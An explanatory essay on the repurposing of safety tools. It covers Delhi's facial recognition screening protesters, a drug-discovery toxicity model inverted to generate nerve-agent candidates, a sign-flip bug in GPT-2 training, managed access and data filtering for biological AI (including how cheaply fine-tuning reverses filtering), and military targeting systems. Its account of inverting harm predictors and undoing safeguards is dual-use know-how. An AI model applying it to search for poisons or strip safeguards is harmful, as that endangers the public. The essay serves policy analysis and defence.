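# How safety tools are repurposed to cause the harms they were meant to prevent

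## What it means for a safety tool to be repurposed

In early 2018 the Delhi High Court told the city's police to test facial recognition software that could help trace missing children, Deccan Herald reported. On 22 December 2019 the police used the software they had installed to trace those children on the crowd at a rally of Prime Minister Narendra Modi. A police spokesman confirmed this use, according to Dawn.

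The software is an example of a safety tool, meaning a system, method or dataset whose stated purpose is to prevent or limit harm. Repurposing means using a safety tool, or a working part of one, for a purpose that causes harm, whoever does it. That may be the tool's owner, as in Delhi, or a neighbouring agency, an army, or an attacker who has obtained the tool or its records. People often disagree about whether the new purpose is harmful. The Delhi police cited intelligence about possible disruptions at the rally, while Apar Gupta of the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights organisation in New Delhi, called the screening an illegal act of mass surveillance that impairs the right to assemble.

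Knowledge or technology is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A technology can be dual-use for decades before anybody repurposes it. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) was an early report to apply the idea to AI. OpenAI, which co-wrote the report, quoted two of its examples in *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018). Surveillance tools can catch terrorists or oppress ordinary citizens, and content filters can bury fake news or manipulate public opinion. Brundage and colleagues doubted that researchers could avoid all work with harmful applications, because so many tasks worth automating have both helpful and harmful uses. Their report covers only deliberate attempts to compromise somebody's security. Repurposing is broader, since a police force that screens a rally may sincerely believe it is keeping people safe.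 *Position* (2026) extends the dual-use point to AI alignment, the techniques that make a model behave as its developers intend. It argues that these methods can serve any purpose, and that whoever defines the intended values determines whether the result protects or oppresses people.

Function creep is the gradual extension of a system beyond its original purpose. Hundreds of publications a year use the term, but Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, could find no earlier paper about the concept. He defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". Each step looks like a small extension, such as one more list or one more event to cover, but after enough steps the system is doing a different kind of thing, which people would have debated if anyone had proposed it outright. Koops considers the term useful,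 though pejorative, because people can use it to call for the debate that the small steps let them skip.

Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, objects that the idea of function creep treats the normal condition of such systems as an exception. He argues that their makers build them to take on new functions, and that the word "creep" suggests a control over later use that nobody had. He points to the European Union's data protection regulation, which forbids processing personal data in ways incompatible with the purpose of collection. Police and intelligence agencies have mandates broad enough to override that rule. Kornweitz is right about the engineering, because nothing in a face matcher limits whose faces it can match. The stated purpose still matters, because it is what a court or the public agreed to. Function creep also differs from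 repurposing in practice. A system can gradually take on harmless new uses, while a thief with a copy of a protective database can repurpose it in an afternoon.

### The five parts of a protective system

Most of these systems have the same five parts. Sensors or stored data provide the input. A model scores each item, and it is a harm classifier if the score represents how harmful or dangerous the item is likely to be. A threshold (the score above which the system or its operator acts) or a list of people and things to look for determines which cases lead to action. The fourth part is the action itself, such as a call to a parent, a blocked message or an arrest. The fifth is the person or body that controls the system.

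Tripathi and Jain's *Explained* describes how this works with faces. The software maps the features of a face in a photograph or video, compares the map with every face in a database, and returns possible matches with a score for each. A human analyst then picks the final match.

For the 2019 rally, the Delhi police used the same matching software to screen a crowd rather than reunite families, and they changed the list of faces it checked against. The Wire, drawing on the Indian Express newspaper, reported that this was the first time they had used a set of faces gathered by filming protests over the years to spot "law and order suspects".

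In a second case, both the user and the action changed. Some Texas school districts have AI licence-plate cameras from Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, and each district can share its data with police agencies across the company's national network. Audit logs from those districts show that outside police searched the data for immigration investigations, which required no change to the cameras or software. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported that several police leaders acknowledged running the searches to help the US Department of Homeland Security. According to The Independent, Flock says that it does not work directly with the department and that customers own the data and decide who sees it.

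When a safety tool is repurposed, the expensive part usually stays in place. A trained facial recognition system can cover many camera feeds for much less than human analysts would cost, as Brundage and colleagues noted in 2018. The News Minute's *Explained* puts the Delhi police network in 2026 at roughly 25,000 cameras, with a command centre at headquarters that connects to others across the city. By comparison, a new list of people to look for is just a folder of photographs. By 2019 the police had three lists: more than 150,000 people with police histories, 2,000 terror suspects, and a set of "rabble-rousers and miscreants" from protest footage. These lists are harder for outsiders to see than the cameras are, and accounts since 2025 have variously put the database at 20,000 known criminals, 300,000 records and 350,000 records.

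In other cases, a different part changes. Researchers inverted a drug-discovery model by reversing the direction of its score, and officials in India's Corbett tiger reserve used wildlife cameras to watch villagers.

### Thresholds and false positives

A lower threshold catches more real cases but also produces more false positives, which are harmless cases that the system marks as harmful. Tripathi and Jain found from the Delhi police's answers to information requests that the force counts a similarity above 80 percent as a positive result. The police gave no reason for choosing 80. They label a weaker match a "false positive" and require corroborating evidence, but they do not necessarily drop it, so a family resemblance could still lead to an investigation.

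A similarity score of 80 percent does not mean there is an 80 percent chance that two pictures show the same person. That chance depends heavily on how rare the wanted person is among the people the system scans. In a hypothetical example, a detector scans a billion items, of which one in a million is harmful. It finds every harmful item and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest.

- Harmful items: 1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1,000, which gives 1,000 true alarms.
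- Harmless items: 999,999,000 × 0.001 = 999,999 false alarms.
- Share of alarms that are true: 1,000 ÷ 1,000,999, or about 0.1 percent.

If only one item in a million is harmful, a detector that catches every harmful item and clears 99.9 percent of harmless ones is still wrong in about 999 of every 1,000 alarms, because harmful items are so rare. Cutting its error rate tenfold would leave about 100 false alarms for each true one. If one item in a hundred were harmful, the same detector scanning a billion items would raise 10 million true alarms and 990,000 false ones, and about 91 percent of its alarms would be right.

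When a safety tool is repurposed, its new target may be far rarer than the old one, and its accuracy in the first job is then a poor guide to its accuracy in the second. Mistakes also have different consequences when people act on the tool's results in a new way. A wrong match in a search for a missing child wastes an officer's time and disappoints a family, while a wrong match at a protest can put a bystander in a police file.

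### Malfunctions, side effects and sales arguments

Delhi also has a case of plain malfunction. In July 2026, students protested over leaked examination papers at Delhi's Jantar Mantar protest site. Roy's *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests* reports that the police told India's Supreme Court their facial recognition system had identified 2,873 people there between 20 and 26 July, and that they used it only to find people with criminal records. In September, Mathrubhumi's *Delhi police facial recognition errors in CJP protest case* (2026) reported that 25 of those flagged had been in jail at the time. Only Civilsdaily, an exam-coaching site and so a weak source, says how many of the flagged people were checked against official records, and it puts the number at 205. If that is right, at least 12 percent of the checked matches were wrong. The real share could well be higher, because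 a prison record exposes a wrong match only if the person was in prison at the time.

A malfunction is a failure at the task the operators set. The incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, classes the jail matches as a malfunction in *Delhi Police Facial Recognition System Misidentifies Jailed Individuals at Protest* (2026). An earlier entry on the same deployment, *Delhi Police Use Facial Recognition to Identify Over 2,500* (2026), raises concerns about privacy and human rights at public assemblies and mentions no error. (Both summaries are AI-generated.) Better software would fix the mistaken matches but make the surveillance more thorough. The police's defence addresses only the list, but the software must measure every face the camera captures to find a listed one.

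A side effect is harm that a tool causes while its original operators use it for its original purpose. Kornweitz gives an example that comes close to repurposing. The World Food Programme, which keeps biometric data on people who receive food aid, announced a partnership to streamline its logistics with Palantir, an American data-analytics firm with ties to the intelligence sector. Red Crescent workers in Syria then feared that the Assad government would think they were supplying data to American agencies and retaliate. The programme said Palantir had no access to the personal data. The workers had reason to be afraid even though nobody had repurposed anything.

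The hardest cases to classify are products whose protective purpose was only ever a sales argument. Innefu Labs, which supplied the Delhi software, sold a range of products to law enforcement, including one it advertised as "AI driven predictive intelligence". Panoptic, the Internet Freedom Foundation's project for tracking facial recognition, pointed this out in December 2019 in *The Delhi Police must stop it's facial recognition system*. It is therefore doubtful that anyone designed this software to find lost children, although that was the reason for acquiring it.

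### Checking a stated purpose

Readers can check such a reason against documents from the time, including court orders, tender papers, contracts, budgets and official replies. The best ones predate the disputed use, because later statements come from people with something to defend. In Delhi the early record is fairly good. After the central government could not give a date for its own software, the court asked for a two-week trial starting by 20 February. A ministry affidavit then credited the system with identifying nearly 3,000 missing children within four days in April, according to The Independent's *Indian police trace 3,000 missing children in just four days*.

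Panoptic's *Delhi Police* recounts that the police also documented the change of purpose in February 2020, when they answered an information request from the Internet Freedom Foundation. They named the missing-children case, *Sadhan Haldar v NCT of Delhi*, as the legal basis for acquiring the software, but gave its purpose as matching faces for police investigation. This is strong evidence because both statements came from the police.

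The High Court later called it "most unacceptable" that the software had not helped to solve a single missing-children case, India TV reported, and the police had put its accuracy at 2 percent in 2018. This is hard to reconcile with the ministry's figure of 3,000 children, though perhaps the ministry was counting matches and the court only cases that a match had solved. When a tool barely works for its protective purpose but stays in use, people may suspect that the purpose was a pretext. The fact that a court pressed for the trial counts against that suspicion here. Panoptic disputed in 2019 that the case contained any clear direction to use the software, but the Carnegie Endowment (2020) wrote that the court had directed its use specifically to find missing children. Deccan Herald's report at the time supports the Carnegie Endowment's account, at least as far as a trial is concerned.

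Documents like these can take a long time to become public. Panoptic's *RTI to Delhi Police on Facial Recognition* reproduces a request asking for the system's purposes and cost, the tender documents and the Innefu work order. The police disclosed their 80 percent threshold in 2022, after several refusals and an appeal to the Central Information Commission.

An agency can also officially change a tool's stated purpose. The News Minute reports that a police order of 9 June 2022 authorised facial recognition to identify "suspected individuals or known criminals". That makes the 2026 protests a weaker example of repurposing than the 2019 rally, because by then the wider use had its own stated purpose. This does not settle whether an internal police order is a sufficient legal basis. India has no statute on facial recognition, and on 13 August 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a challenge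 to its use on protesters. According to The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026), the petition claims that the police had earlier described the technology as meant only for tracing missing persons and identifying the dead.

### Grades of evidence

Evidence of repurposing comes in four grades. The first is a laboratory demonstration, in which researchers show under controlled conditions that a tool can do the harmful thing, but not whether anyone has used it that way. The second is documented use, which rests on official records, system logs, court findings or the operator's own admission. The Texas audit logs belong here because police leaders confirmed the searches, although the logs alone do not show that an arrest followed. The third is a credible report from journalists or investigators who have a traceable basis for what they write,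 where the underlying records are not public or the operator disputes the account. The fourth is a warning about what could happen. Most of the 2018 report on malicious use belongs in this grade. It described its scenarios as illustrations of plausible uses, with the caveat that some might not be technically possible within five years, or might not come about even if they were.

Each claim gets its own grade, because one case usually contains several claims. The Delhi police's screening of the 2019 rally is documented, because their spokesman confirmed it. Their use of faces from protest footage to do so is a credible report, which originated with the Indian Express. The 2026 petition's further claim, that the police linked protesters' biometric data to permanent national criminal databases, is still an allegation. The police maintain that they looked only for people with criminal records.

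## Using a harm predictor to search for harm

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, that looks for drugs against rare diseases, ran a well-known laboratory demonstration of repurposing in 2021. Its researchers had built models that predict toxicity so that their design software would avoid poisonous molecules. For the demonstration, they reused the toxicity predictor and the program that generates molecules. The essential change was to one sign in a formula, which made the software favour poisonous molecules instead.

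### How a score steers a generator

A generative model produces new examples of the kind of thing it learned from, such as molecules or sentences. Most of its initial output is unremarkable, so developers use scores to steer it. The generator produces a batch of candidates, separate models score each one, and training adjusts the generator to produce more like those that scored highly. After many rounds, most of its output scores highly.

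In drug design, the reward equals predicted usefulness minus a weight times predicted harm. For a candidate molecule x:

R(x) = U(x) − w × H(x)

U(x) is the predicted usefulness, for example how strongly the molecule should act on a disease. H(x) is the harm predictor's output. The weight w is a positive number that sets how much usefulness the designers will give up to avoid a given amount of harm. Changing the minus to a plus turns avoidance into search:

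R(x) = U(x) + w × H(x)

In a hypothetical example, both predictions run from 0 to 1 and w is 1. Molecule A has a usefulness of 0.8 and a harm of 0.1, while molecule B has a usefulness of 0.7 and a harm of 0.9.

- With the minus sign, A scores 0.7 and B scores −0.2, so the generator moves towards A.
- With the plus sign, A scores 0.9 and B scores 1.6, so the generator moves towards B.

Neither predictor needs retraining for this change. The usefulness term still keeps the search among molecules that have some effect on the body.

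A more accurate harm predictor helps people find harmful things as well as avoid them, because both searches rely on the same ranking. Suppose a model ranks a million molecules from safest to most toxic. A drug company would discard the most toxic ones, which are the ones a poisoner would want. If the model mistakenly ranks a lethal molecule among the safe ones, the company may waste money developing it and the poisoner will overlook it, so correcting the mistake helps them both. Toxicologists therefore cannot make the model better at warning of toxicity without also making it better at finding poisons, unless they control who uses it or what it learns.

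### The drug company's experiment

The idea came from an invitation to give a conference talk on how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, runs the conference every two years to discuss scientific developments that could affect the treaties on chemical and biological weapons. The researchers had worked on toxicity for years without considering misuse. Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist at the company, told Chemistry World that within five minutes of discussing it they realised they only had to "flip a little inequality symbol in our code".

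The company's generator, MegaSyn, normally rewards predicted activity against a disease target and penalises predicted toxicity. For the experiment, Urbina and colleagues rewarded both. In under six hours on an in-house server, MegaSyn produced 40,000 molecules that scored above the team's threshold. They included the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons, none of which were in the training data. Many of the rest were new, and some had higher predicted toxicity than VX. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the computer was a 2015 Mac. Urbina told the magazine that the run was no different from the company's ordinary searches for drugs.

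The team made none of the molecules and did not check whether anyone could make them. Urbina and the chief executive, Sean Ekins, wondered whether they had crossed an ethical line just by running the program, and they decided not to narrow down the results further. They left the details of the method out of their 2022 commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* and followed it that July with a letter, *A teachable moment for dual-use*. They also briefed the White House science office.

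Urbina took the known weapons in the output as a sign that the search had reached the right region. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the team had aimed the search at substances similar to VX, though without giving the software VX's structure. The scores of the new molecules are more doubtful, because their properties were unlike those of the pesticides, pollutants and drugs that the toxicity model was mainly trained on, and predictions tend to get worse further from the training data. Picking the top scorers from a large pool also favours molecules whose toxicity the model has overestimated. Urbina expected false positives, but he thought there was a real possibility that something on the list was more potent than VX.

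Shahar Avin, who works on risk at the University of Cambridge, was surprised less by the result than by the field's shock at it. He saw using a toxicity model to search for toxic molecules as an obvious "red team" test, in which developers look for ways to misuse their own system. He told Chemistry World that the company had thought of it so late showed how far behind the field was on responsible innovation.

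### The same reversal by accident

OpenAI had already reversed a score without meaning to. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a chosen style, such as a positive tone. Human raters looked at four continuations at a time and picked the best. A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict their choices. The language model then trained to raise the predicted rating, minus a penalty for drifting away from ordinary text:

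R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the opening passage, y is the continuation and r(x, y) is the predicted rating. The model in training gives the continuation a probability of π(y|x), and the original model gives it ρ(y|x). The logarithm is large when the model in training is likely to produce text that the original would rarely have produced, and β sets the size of the penalty for this. Without the penalty, the model can get high predicted ratings with incoherent text.

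A bug introduced when the team reorganised its code flipped the sign of the reward. That would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model optimised for negative sentiment while staying close to natural language. The instructions told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model quickly learned to produce only that, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only when training had finished. They called the result "maximally bad output" and suggested copying Toyota's Andon cord, which would have let any rater stop the training.

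The OpenAI case was a malfunction rather than repurposing, since nobody wanted the output. The evidence for it is good, because the operators reported their own mistake. The mechanism was much like that of the drug experiment. In both cases, a second term in the objective kept the results realistic. MegaSyn's molecules had to be active in the body, and GPT-2's sentences had to resemble ordinary text. The OpenAI case also shows how a clear instruction about what to avoid can end up defining what a system aims for.

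### From a predicted poison to a weapon

Critics of the MegaSyn experiment argued that a molecule with a high toxicity score is still far from being a usable weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had shown "time and again" that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. She thought regulation could be premature until someone showed that the technology could readily help people develop weapons.

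In Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*, cancer researcher Chris Bassil listed the practical obstacles to producing a new substance. It has to be stable enough to use, its maker needs raw materials and manufacturing capacity, and regulators oversee each step. He wrote that these obstacles partly explain why AI had not produced a series of miracle drugs, and he expected them to limit new poisons too, at least in the near term. Sciencebase's *Whoops! AI might have invented 40000 new toxic nerve agents…but probably not* raised the possibility that the predictions were wrong and none of the molecules was toxic.

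Jeffrey Kovac, a chemist at the University of Tennessee who writes on scientific ethics, had a different objection. He told Chemistry World that existing chemical weapons are already very toxic, so it was unclear whether designing more toxic ones would make a qualitative difference.

Urbina and colleagues had conceded part of this in their commentary, writing that making a dangerous substance still takes some knowledge of chemistry or toxicology. But they argued that machine learning was sharply lowering the technical barriers. Software for planning how to make a molecule was already available, some of it free. Hundreds of companies would make molecules to order, with few checks in the team's view, and research on automated laboratories was bringing the whole cycle of designing, making and testing within reach. Elana Fertig, a computational scientist at Johns Hopkins University, agreed that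 generating so many candidates so easily could speed up weapons work despite the practical difficulties.

A later review of cancer drug design, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, separates two claims that much of the press coverage had merged. The experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-design system, but not that any particular molecule was toxic. According to the review, the danger lies in how easy the system is to redirect, whether or not any particular molecule is toxic. This is mostly right, although the search is dangerous only if the predictor guiding it is roughly accurate. Kovac's objection is harder to answer, because anyone able to make a new nerve agent could presumably make an old one. New designs would matter most if they helped people get around government controls, a possibility the team also raised.

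Automation has since advanced in the direction the team described. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) covered a report from RAND, an American research institute whose researchers have been studying how AI agents reduce the expertise needed for work in biology. The report's lead author, Steph Guerra, said that the field had fortunately not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds.

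### Restricting access to the models

In 2022 Urbina and colleagues proposed that developers keep such models on their own servers and let outsiders query them through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Ekins suggested that an API could return only molecules with low predicted toxicity and cap the number a user could generate. Such a cap would hinder a chemist checking a few candidates much less than someone running a large search. The team also suggested waiting lists, so that a company could verify users' credentials before granting access.

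Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, turned similar ideas into a general scheme for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation. One of their examples is a harm predictor that estimates how deadly an emerging virus is, or how easily it spreads. It can guide vaccine development, but a malicious user could use it to help design a worse variant. The framework sorts tools into four risk levels and would openly release only those at the lowest level. For the other three, users would have to show that they are legitimate. The requirements would be easier for those who only use an API, because the developer can monitor use and keep its safeguards in place. Someone who downloads the whole model can remove those safeguards, and the developer cannot take the model back.

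Some companies already work this way, partly for commercial reasons. Google DeepMind lets anyone query a version of AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting protein structures, but allows only academic and other non-commercial users to download the model. EvolutionaryScale offers its protein model ESM3 through an API and openly releases only a smaller version. Owens reported in August 2026 that Anthropic had withheld protein design and other biological research abilities from general users of its most capable model. Other schemes are less advanced. A month after publishing its framework, NTI still had to finish defining the risk levels and build a platform to demonstrate the approach. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, plans managed access for its pandemic-preparedness platform but is still working out the other layers of protection.

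Restrictions are rare across the field. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* collected 1,196 models released since September 2024 and found documented safeguards for 3.2 percent of them. More than half of the models with safeguards were general-purpose language models from leading companies, which rely heavily on output filters. Among the other models, 1.4 percent, or fewer than 20, had documented safeguards. Only 3.8 percent of all the models were available solely through an API. Many of these models probably pose little danger, so the low figure is not alarming in itself, but any protection safeguards provide covers a very small part of the field.

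An experiment on copying models comes closest to measuring what restricted access achieves. Carter and Butchello noted that a competent user with a model's code, its training data and enough computing power can build an equivalent model. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI coding agents could do this without the code. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave each agent the original training data, one graphics processor for 12 hours and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing a tool. The agents had no internet access.

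The developers of one tool, a molecular design program, have never released its code or trained model. All four agents roughly matched it on the chosen measure, the share of valid molecules, averaging between 99.2 and 101.6 percent of the original's score. They needed only the abstract, and an attempt cost $12.73 on average. The test was easy because the original already scored close to the maximum, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues do not claim that the copies were as good overall. No agent clearly reproduced the most complex tool in the study, a protein-design program. One agent appeared to match it but had built a lookup table of known structures.

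The result still weakens the case for protecting a simple tool by withholding only its code. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) concludes that safeguards on a closed tool may fail if outsiders can reconstruct it from limited public information. However, the agents had the training data, which an outsider might lack.

### Leaving dangerous data out

The other main approach is to control what a model learns. Developers of biological models have done this when they wanted to release a model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run it. The training data for Evo 2, a model of genomes, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants. EvolutionaryScale left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data for the open version of ESM3. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological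 models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited such filtering to justify releasing weights openly.

In early work on language models, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and trained Anthropic models from scratch without it. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33 percent relative to the random-guessing baseline, while the models kept their useful abilities. The text the classifier sets aside is a collection of dangerous material that somebody has to guard or delete. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text on dual-use biology and then tested whether fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, could restore the missing knowledge. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of it.

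Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, ran the corresponding test on biological models. They trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins, increasingly so at larger sizes, and left their performance on other proteins largely unchanged. One task was to predict how a mutation affects a protein. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99 percent as much on the rest. The 36 percent figure has a wide 95 percent confidence interval, from 13 to 60 percent. Most of the measured loss on this task also came from a single family of viruses, so the average is a poor guide to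 how well filtering would work for any other family.

Fine-tuning on the removed proteins undid the protection by restoring the lost performance, and it took at most about $80 of computing time even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that somebody could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100, even though it withstood thousands of training steps. Both estimates assume that the person has suitable data and enough skill to use it. Filtering may still be a real obstacle for someone who has neither, but it is a weak reason to release a model to everybody when the missing data can be downloaded for free.

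Because the same knowledge can be used to avoid harm or to search for it, filtering out data about viruses makes a model less useful to vaccine designers as well as attackers. One alternative is to keep the data but restrict who can train on it. Guerra proposed a tiered system in which legitimate scientists could use the datasets most open to misuse, although Owens points out that limiting what is public risks slowing research. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia researcher, discusses NTI's framework alongside a policy paper in *Science* on governing biological data. One proposal, Biosecurity Data Levels, would divide pathogen data into five tiers according to how much they could contribute to dangerous abilities in a trained model, with technical restrictions for each tier. It has separate rules for newly created dual-use data, where control is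 more realistic because nobody has downloaded a copy yet.

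## Target recognition: from sparing civilians to selecting targets

Military software raises the same problem as the toxicity predictor. Target discrimination means telling lawful military targets apart from civilians and civilian objects, and the law of war requires every attacker to do it. Software that does it well can stop a commander from bombing a hospital. It can also give the commander a longer list of targets, because a model that separates civilians from fighters also identifies the fighters.

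### The humanitarian case

In April 2018 governments met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. On the usual definition, which *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) sets out, these are systems that can select and attack targets without further human input once someone has activated them. The American delegation opposed a ban. Its working paper, the United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), listed five ways in which such technology could protect civilians:

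- Munitions can destroy or disarm themselves. Some anti-aircraft shells already do so after a set time, which makes a missed shot less dangerous when it comes down.
- AI can make commanders more aware of civilians and civilian buildings on the battlefield.
- Planning software can predict a weapon's effects more accurately and more often.
- Automated target identification and guidance can make weapons more accurate, so that a smaller warhead is enough.
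- Robots can scout ahead of a patrol, which gives soldiers less reason to fire hastily in self-defence.

As an example of how AI could make commanders more aware of civilians, the paper describes a Pentagon effort to analyse surveillance video automatically, with a footnote linking to an article about Project Maven. Commanders may have hours of footage to consider, and they can miss civilians or, in good faith, mistake them for fighters. If software picks out "objects of interest", analysts can search more of the footage. A commander who learns that a hospital is nearby can then call off the attack or refer the decision to a superior. The argument is reasonable, but operators choose which objects the software looks for, and the paper says only that greater awareness of civilians "could" be one result of faster analysis.

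Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* that robots could eventually follow the law of war better than human soldiers do, though not perfectly. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the situation is clear, and it feels no fear or anger. It could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. Arkin's example was the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Investigators blamed the 290 deaths on human error by overwhelmed personnel (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

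Arkin's argument is strongest for soldiers who have seconds to decide whether a stranger is a threat. Much modern targeting happens far from the fighting, where an out-of-date file is more likely than fear to cause errors. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He warned that AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors.

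### The same score as a veto and as a search

Suppose a model looks at what an army knows about a person, x, and estimates the probability s(x) that the person is a fighter. The probability that the person is a civilian is then 1 − s(x). With a threshold t, the army can use the score in two ways:

- Veto: cancel a planned strike if s(x) < t.
- Search: nominate a person for attack if s(x) > t.

Urbina and colleagues had to change a sign to make their drug software look for poisons. The army doesn't need to do even that. It only has to change whom it scores and what it does with the result. When the army uses the model as a veto, analysts have already chosen a target for other reasons, and the model can only take people off the list. When the army uses it to search for targets, the model scores everybody and adds people to the list.

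The difference greatly affects accuracy. For example, a hypothetical model flags 90 percent of fighters and wrongly flags 5 percent of civilians.

- As a veto: analysts have nominated 1,000 people, of whom 500 are fighters. The model keeps 450 fighters and 25 civilians on the list, so about 5 percent of those left are civilians.
- As a search: the army scores 1 million adults, of whom 20,000 are fighters. The model flags 18,000 fighters and 49,000 civilians, so about 73 percent of those flagged are civilians.

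The same model removes 95 percent of the civilians from an existing target list, but produces a list made up mostly of civilians when it is used to search for new targets. The law of war presumes that people are civilians. Vetoing targets is consistent with that presumption, while searching for them means overturning it for each person the model selects.

### Scoring people in Gaza

The best-known search of this kind is Lavender, an Israeli system that scores residents of Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. In 2024 Human Rights Watch examined Lavender and three other digital tools, one of which monitors evacuations. The Israeli military has used all four in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Human Rights Watch drew on public statements by Israeli officials, media reports, interviews, and data the military had published online, apparently by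 mistake.

In a February 2023 presentation, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that the unit first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool uses positive-unlabelled learning, a method used when developers have confirmed examples of what they want to find but none of anything else. Here the positives are people the military already suspects of belonging to a militant group. Everybody else is unlabelled, a mixture of civilians and undiscovered members. The algorithm learns which features distinguish the suspects and searches the rest of the population for those features.

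The computer scientists Charles Elkan and Keith Noto showed in 2008 when this can work. Let K mean that a person is on the list of known members, and M that the person really is a member. If the known members are a random sample of all members, then

P(K|x) = c × P(M|x)

where c is the share of members whom the list already contains. Since c is the same for everyone, ranking people by their resemblance to the list also ranks them by their probability of membership. But intelligence agencies do not find militants at random. They find the ones who are easiest to detect, and they may put some people on the list by mistake. The score then measures how closely a person resembles past suspects, which is a different thing from membership.

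A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then head of Unit 8200, describes a similar "target machine". The features that could raise a person's score include belonging to a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. Human Rights Watch points out that people in conflict zones may change phones because of the emergency. The same is surely true of addresses, so a war can raise civilians' scores in such a system. Because the training data contain no confirmed civilians, the developers cannot use them to count how many civilians the model wrongly flags, and have to investigate flagged people separately.

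Officers reportedly set the score above which the military can mark someone as a target. This makes Lavender a decision-support system, meaning software that analyses data and recommends actions to a human who decides. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) cites reports that some soldiers had 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000.

Two related tools deal with buildings and locations. Human Rights Watch had firmer evidence for some parts of its account than for others:

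| Tool | Output | Confirmed or acknowledged | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender | A suspicion score for each person | The military acknowledges, in general terms, a database that cross-references intelligence | Officers choose the threshold for marking targets |
| The Gospel | A list of structures to attack | Articles on the Israeli forces' website describe such a tool, and one from 2023 names it | Its categories include militants' family homes and civilian "power targets", which the military attacks to shock the population |
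| Where's Daddy? | An alert when a marked person enters a location | Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function | The location is often a family home, where the military then attacks |

Where's Daddy? is the clearest example of a system whose information could be used either to spare civilians or to select targets. A commander who wanted to spare a suspect's children would need to know when he was at home with them. According to the reports, the military used the alert that he was home as a signal to strike. The underlying phone data also don't reliably show where a person is, because a phone may have changed hands and the usual ways of locating one are too imprecise for such attacks.

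Lavender fits the definition of repurposing less well, because the officer's presentation describes a tool meant from the start to find militants. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the military used the four tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. The evidence that the tools exist is therefore much stronger than the evidence linking them to particular deaths.

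### Project Maven

Project Maven began in 2017 as the Pentagon's effort to analyse drone video with AI. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* (2026) describes Maven's early purpose as countering car bombs by searching footage for activity that resembled earlier attacks. The journalist Katrina Manson reports that the American military was using Maven's computer vision in Somalia by December 2017. Four months later, the Geneva working paper presented the project as a way to notice civilians.

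Google was one of the contractors. When the news site Gizmodo revealed its role in March 2018, the company said that the technology flagged images for human review and was for non-offensive uses only. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, assured employees that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. Thousands of them signed a letter of protest, replying that her assurance ruled out only a narrow set of direct uses and that, once Google had delivered the technology, the military could easily use it to assist with those tasks. Google then decided not to renew the contract.

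As the employees had recognized, software that only flags images for human review, and never launches anything, can still supply the list from which people choose what to attack. Shoker and Dorsey make a similar criticism of the "red lines" that AI companies draw today. They argue that promises about fully autonomous weapons set a low bar and distract from the decision-support tools the companies are helping to build.

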